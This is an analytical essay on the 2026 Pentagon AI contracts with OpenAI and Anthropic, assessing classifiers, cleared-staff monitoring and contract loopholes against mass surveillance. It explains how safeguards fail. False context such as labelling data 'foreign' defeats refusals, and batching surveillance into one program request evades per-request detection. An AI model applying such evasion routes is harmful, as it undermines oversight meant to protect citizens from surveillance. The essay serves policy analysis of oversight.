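If $c$ is 20%, about 22% of forbidden uses get through, and a fourth safeguard of the same kind, such as an engineer who reads only the text that the classifier has already checked, would hardly change this. An engineer who can ask the agency where it bought the records might reduce $c$ itself, so cleared staff are most useful when they have access to people and contracts as well as logs.

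The protections also cover different dangers. OpenAI argues that cloud-only hosting rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on the device. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* adds that cloud systems are easier to control, or to cut off if something goes wrong, but could still run automated decision-making.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, doubts that the cloud-only restriction changes much. Writing in a personal capacity in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, he points out that autonomous drones are attractive mainly because they keep working when an enemy jams their signals, which requires a model on board. He therefore thinks nobody was ever likely to fly a killer drone with a large model in the cloud. He thinks OpenAI's models may eventually help people select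 targets, which cloud hosting would not prevent. Cloud hosting does not prevent surveillance either, and OpenAI does not include it in its list of protections against surveillance.

Barak makes a more interesting argument about surveillance. No safety stack can be perfect, he writes, but it does not have to be perfect to prevent mass surveillance, precisely because such surveillance is "mass". Spelled out, the argument seems to run as follows:

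1. Watching a whole population requires the model to do a very large amount of work.
2. The safeguards have a chance to notice each piece of that work.
3. Even if they miss most pieces, they will almost certainly notice some.
4. Once they do, someone can stop the rest.

The first step depends on how the agency uses the model. If the analyst has the model read three million records of about 100 words each, 100,000 words at a time, the job takes 3,000 separate runs. A classifier that recognises only 1% of such runs is then practically certain to flag at least one, if its misses are independent. The analyst could instead ask the model to write a short program that groups people by their movements, and run it on an ordinary database. The surveillance would cover as many people, but the classifier would have only one request to examine, with a 1% chance of flagging it.

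Barak thinks the contract provides the necessary conditions for success, but that it is too soon to tell whether they are sufficient. He thinks success will depend mainly on the safeguards and monitoring that OpenAI builds, and that the need for clearances will make this work harder. He accepts that secrecy makes abuse harder to detect, and notes that the public might never have learned of the NSA's overreach without Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked its documents in 2013. OpenAI plans to start with the least risky and most familiar uses, an approach he considers essential.

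### Amodei's memo

Within hours of OpenAI's deal, Amodei sent Anthropic's staff a 1,600-word memo about it. He granted that approaches like OpenAI's do not have "zero efficacy", but judged them to be "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military applications. Safety theatre means measures that look protective but protect very little. The Information's *TITV Breaking News* (2026) announced on March 4 that the outlet had published the memo in full.

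The Decoder quotes his technical argument that a model cannot determine whose data it is analysing or whether a person is in the loop. He added that refusals are unreliable and that a user can often get around them simply by giving the model false information about the data.

Amodei did not explain how he arrived at 20%, but treating it as a detection rate helps show where he and Barak disagree. If an agency makes 20 forbidden searches and the controls have an independent 20% chance of recognising each one, they have about a 99% chance of recognising at least one, so Barak's argument works even with Amodei's number. But if someone has labelled the whole dataset "foreign", the controls miss all 20 searches for the same reason. If a shared failure like this occurs in four out of five surveillance programmes, the controls detect at most one programme in five, however many searches each involves.

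Barak's argument is therefore strong when people aren't hiding anything, as when analysts gradually stretch a lawful task into an unlawful one, but weak when an agency deceives the controls in the same way each time. Red lines are needed partly to stop that kind of deception, so Amodei's objection seems stronger than Barak's argument.

The objection's implications for cleared staff are less clear. The passages The Decoder quotes discuss refusals, jailbreaks and classifiers, not monitoring by a developer's employees, so citing the 80% as Amodei's estimate of how often such employees would fail would be a mistake. If anything, his point about context is a reason to have staff present, since they can at least ask where the data came from.

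One story in the memo raises doubts about the purpose of such safeguards. Palantir, a data-analysis company through which Anthropic had supplied government agencies, had offered Anthropic and OpenAI a classifier that would supposedly block certain uses. The Decoder cites a person it describes as familiar with OpenAI's plans, who says OpenAI is not working with Palantir on its defence work. Amodei believed Palantir had assumed that Anthropic's real problem was unhappy employees, who needed something that "placates them or makes what is happening invisible to them". TechRadar reports that he suspected OpenAI of "placating employees" too. A few employees with clearances could easily serve this purpose, because they would reassure other staff even if they saw almost nothing.

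In the memo, Amodei was criticising a rival that had just won the business his own company was losing. He soon apologised for its tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), calling the memo an out-of-date assessment that did not reflect his "careful or considered views". But he did not identify any claim in it as false, and he had a reason to be conciliatory because he still hoped for a settlement with the department. In a later post on thezvi, *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, Mowshowitz judged that most of the memo was correct technical explanation, mixed with some ill-considered remarks.

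Barak, who works at OpenAI, makes nearly the same point about context, so the point does not depend on Amodei's motives. He imagines a tax agency that has replaced its staff with AI agents. An agent ordered to audit someone may be unable to tell that the agency's leaders chose that person for political reasons. A human official who reads the news after work can figure that out. She can also refuse the order or talk to a journalist, and Barak fears that obedient agents would do neither.

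### What the contract language leaves open

A supervisor who objects to a use of an AI system needs a rule to cite. The negotiations produced several rules that look firm but may give her little support.

The best-known example comes from the new contract the department offered Anthropic. According to Emil Michael's wording, as relayed by Mowshowitz, the department would ensure "appropriate human oversight", monitor the system, and keep the ability to override or disable it "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers considered "as appropriate" a loophole.

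Without the qualifier "appropriate", the department would break its promise by using any system that nobody can switch off. The qualifier means it breaks the promise only if it also believes that an off switch would be appropriate. The department is unlikely to use a system under those conditions, so the promise restricts very little. The word causes the same problem in Directive 3000.09, but a contract could have given an outside party the right to enforce the requirement.

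The department may still have had a good reason for wanting flexibility. An enemy who gained control of an override could disable a system during a battle, and Mowshowitz accepts that avoiding this is highly reasonable. The contract could have given supervisors something definite to check by listing such exceptions, or by requiring a senior official to record a reason each time one was made.

According to Mowshowitz, the department eventually offered to drop most uses of the phrase but insisted on being able to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans. Amodei's memo similarly says that, at the end of the talks, the Pentagon would have accepted Anthropic's terms if the company had deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data", which matched the scenario Anthropic feared most. The two accounts may share sources, so they may not be independent evidence.

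OpenAI's terms directly address that scenario in a clause the company added on March 2, after criticism from employees and the public. The clause covers deliberate surveillance, tracking and monitoring of Americans. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, thinks it is an improvement if the department acts in good faith. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he also imagines how an "evil" department lawyer might get around it. The lawyer argues that "surveillance" has a narrow meaning in foreign intelligence law, which covers intercepting communications but not analysing purchased data. The lawyer also argues that "tracking" and "monitoring" imply watching someone over time, so a single search for everyone who visited a certain mosque is neither.

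The first of these arguments looks weak, because the clause mentions purchased data and would be almost pointless if purchased data never counted. The second is harder to dismiss, because the analyst's request is a single search with no named target. An engineer who objected to it might have to argue with the department's lawyers about the meaning of "tracking". Emelia Probasco of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Scientific American that "whole armies of lawyers" are trying to interpret the phrase "illegal surveillance of Americans".

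The limit on weapons is also conditional. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Amodei objected in the memo that Hegseth could change the policy on his own. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen the limit. Almost all the legal opinions Mowshowitz had seen disagreed, but he sees a case for OpenAI's reading of the weapons clause because the clause cites the 2023 directive by date. The disagreement became more important in June, when Trump ordered the department to update that directive.

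### Who makes operational decisions

Amodei wrote in his apology that no private company should be involved in the military's operational decisions, and that Anthropic's two exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas". Altman reportedly also holds that these decisions belong to the government.

The distinction makes sense for a contract but is hard to apply to a single request. A forward-deployed engineer would encounter mass surveillance as a particular search that an officer wants for an operation. If the engineer asks what the search is for, to check whether it crosses a red line, the officer may feel that a contractor is interfering with a mission. Defence officials had already told Axios that they feared such questions from Anthropic.

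Altman's other statements do not resolve this. According to Mowshowitz, Altman has said both that it is not up to OpenAI to decide what the law allows and that OpenAI would refuse unconstitutional uses even if the department considered them legal. Mowshowitz could not reconcile the two. Altman may mean that OpenAI leaves ordinary legal questions to the department and refuses only in flagrant cases. If so, an engineer could halt an openly unconstitutional programme but not the analyst's search, which may well be lawful.

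### Google's terms and the May agreements

OpenAI asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI developer. This could have made red lines easier to enforce, since the department would gain nothing by switching to a supplier that refused the same uses. But Google's April agreement reportedly gives the company no veto over lawful uses, which suggests that red lines did not become easier to enforce.

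OpenAI does not claim a veto in its published contract excerpts either, because the department may use the system for all lawful purposes. But it claims full discretion over its safety stack. If the stack blocks a lawful search and the department has to accept the block, OpenAI has a veto in practice. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI expects the department to respect such refusals, while others doubt both that refusals can stop the department and that the contract permits them. A developer without any veto would be in a worse position, because its staff could hardly insist on a block that the contract did not support.

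The department then reached agreements with several companies for its classified networks in May. Robo Rhythms' opinion piece *Amodei’s Leaked Memo Was Right and the Apology Was the Mistake* claims that these contracts confirmed everything the memo had predicted. That claim is too strong, because the full contracts are not public and outsiders cannot tell which safeguards they include or whether those safeguards work.

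The number of suppliers affects a developer's leverage, whatever the contract terms. In early March, Claude Gov was the only large language model running on classified networks, according to Mowshowitz, so the department would have lost something valuable if Anthropic had withdrawn it. Michael wanted to avoid relying on one company. "I want all of them", he said in a podcast that Fortune (2026) quotes. Using several suppliers is sensible because it protects the military if one fails or goes bankrupt, but it also weakens a developer's threat to end its contract, which is the only remedy OpenAI has named.

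### What has come out since

The three-month implementation period should have ended around the start of June. Public reporting since then has covered products and refusals more than cleared employees. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported on August 31 that the Pentagon had approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work after months of security testing. This fits OpenAI's plan to begin with less risky uses. But unclassified work doesn't require clearances, so the approval is not evidence of supervision by cleared staff.

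A week later, Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", a detail obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. It is unclear whether this request was part of the February agreement or a different contract. Udinmwen (2026), in *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*, describes the contract language as disputed.

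A model with strong safeguards can have a low refusal rate, just as careful approvers can have a high approval rate. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is forbidden, and the current model refuses it along with 50 legitimate ones. The department has good reason to complain about the 50. But if the developer aims for the lowest possible refusal rate, a model that refuses nothing scores better than one that refuses only the forbidden request. A better target would count wrongful refusals and wrongful answers separately.

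OpenAI wrote in February that it would not remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work, and the Pentagon's request alone is not evidence that it has. But if the model on the classified network does refuse less, the classifiers and the cleared staff have to catch more.

### The four conditions for OpenAI's cleared staff

The table shows how far OpenAI's arrangement meets each condition, based on the public record. It covers only the cleared employees and excludes the classifiers, which may block a use without the employees' involvement.

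| Condition | Public evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| See the activity | OpenAI claims that it can verify use, but has not described what its staff can read | Unknown |
| Judge it correctly | The staff include safety researchers, but may lack the legal facts | Probably met for a misbehaving model, unknown for forbidden use |
| Stop it in time | OpenAI can update classifiers and end the contract, but has described no power for staff to halt a use | Unknown |
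| Authority and independence | OpenAI employs the staff, and the department is its customer | Authority unknown, independence unmet |

**Seeing the activity.** OpenAI says its deployment architecture, including the classifiers, allows independent verification. Verification requires some information to reach OpenAI or its cleared staff, so they can probably see more than Anthropic told the courts it could. But "verify" might mean reading full requests or only receiving a count of blocked ones. Even with full access, a few people reading a small random sample would usually miss a rare forbidden use. They might also lack the need to know for the projects that matter most.

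Researchers who study how models misbehave are unusually well qualified to notice an agent evading its restrictions. Microsoft's digital escorts lacked this kind of skill, so OpenAI's arrangement is better in at least one important respect. But to judge whether a search is forbidden, the staff would need to know where the records came from, which authority the analyst is using and what the contract means by "tracking". OpenAI has not disclosed whether the department must give them this information, or whether lawyers with clearances support them.

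Ending a contract is too slow to stop the analyst's search, which takes minutes, and may be slow even against a long programme. Trump gave agencies six months to remove Anthropic's technology, and Amodei promised to keep supplying the department, with support from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition required. OpenAI's discretion over its safety stack could allow a faster response, because an engineer who discovered a forbidden use might be able to get a classifier changed within hours to block it. If each update has to pass an inspection first, OpenAI would need the department's cooperation. The department might also regard a sudden new block as an attempt to disable a system it depends on, which Trump's June memorandum tells agencies to prevent.

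**Authority and independence.** Some OpenAI employees probably want to enforce the red lines, and many had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's position (Fortune, 2026). But they are not independent of their employer's customer, and they have seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI could protect engineers who object, for instance by letting cleared staff report directly to its board and promising not to move anyone off the project for objecting. It has announced no such protection, and even if it did, it could not protect itself from the department's response.

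OpenAI could clear up several unknowns without revealing secrets. Barak argues that companies working in classified settings should at least be public about the process, even if they cannot report everything. OpenAI could publish the number of cleared employees, the share of projects they may enter, and whether any of them can pause a use without first asking the department. It could also publish how many objections they have raised and how many of those led to a change. Zero objections could mean that nobody had misused the model or that the staff had seen too little to object. Planted test cases would help distinguish the two.
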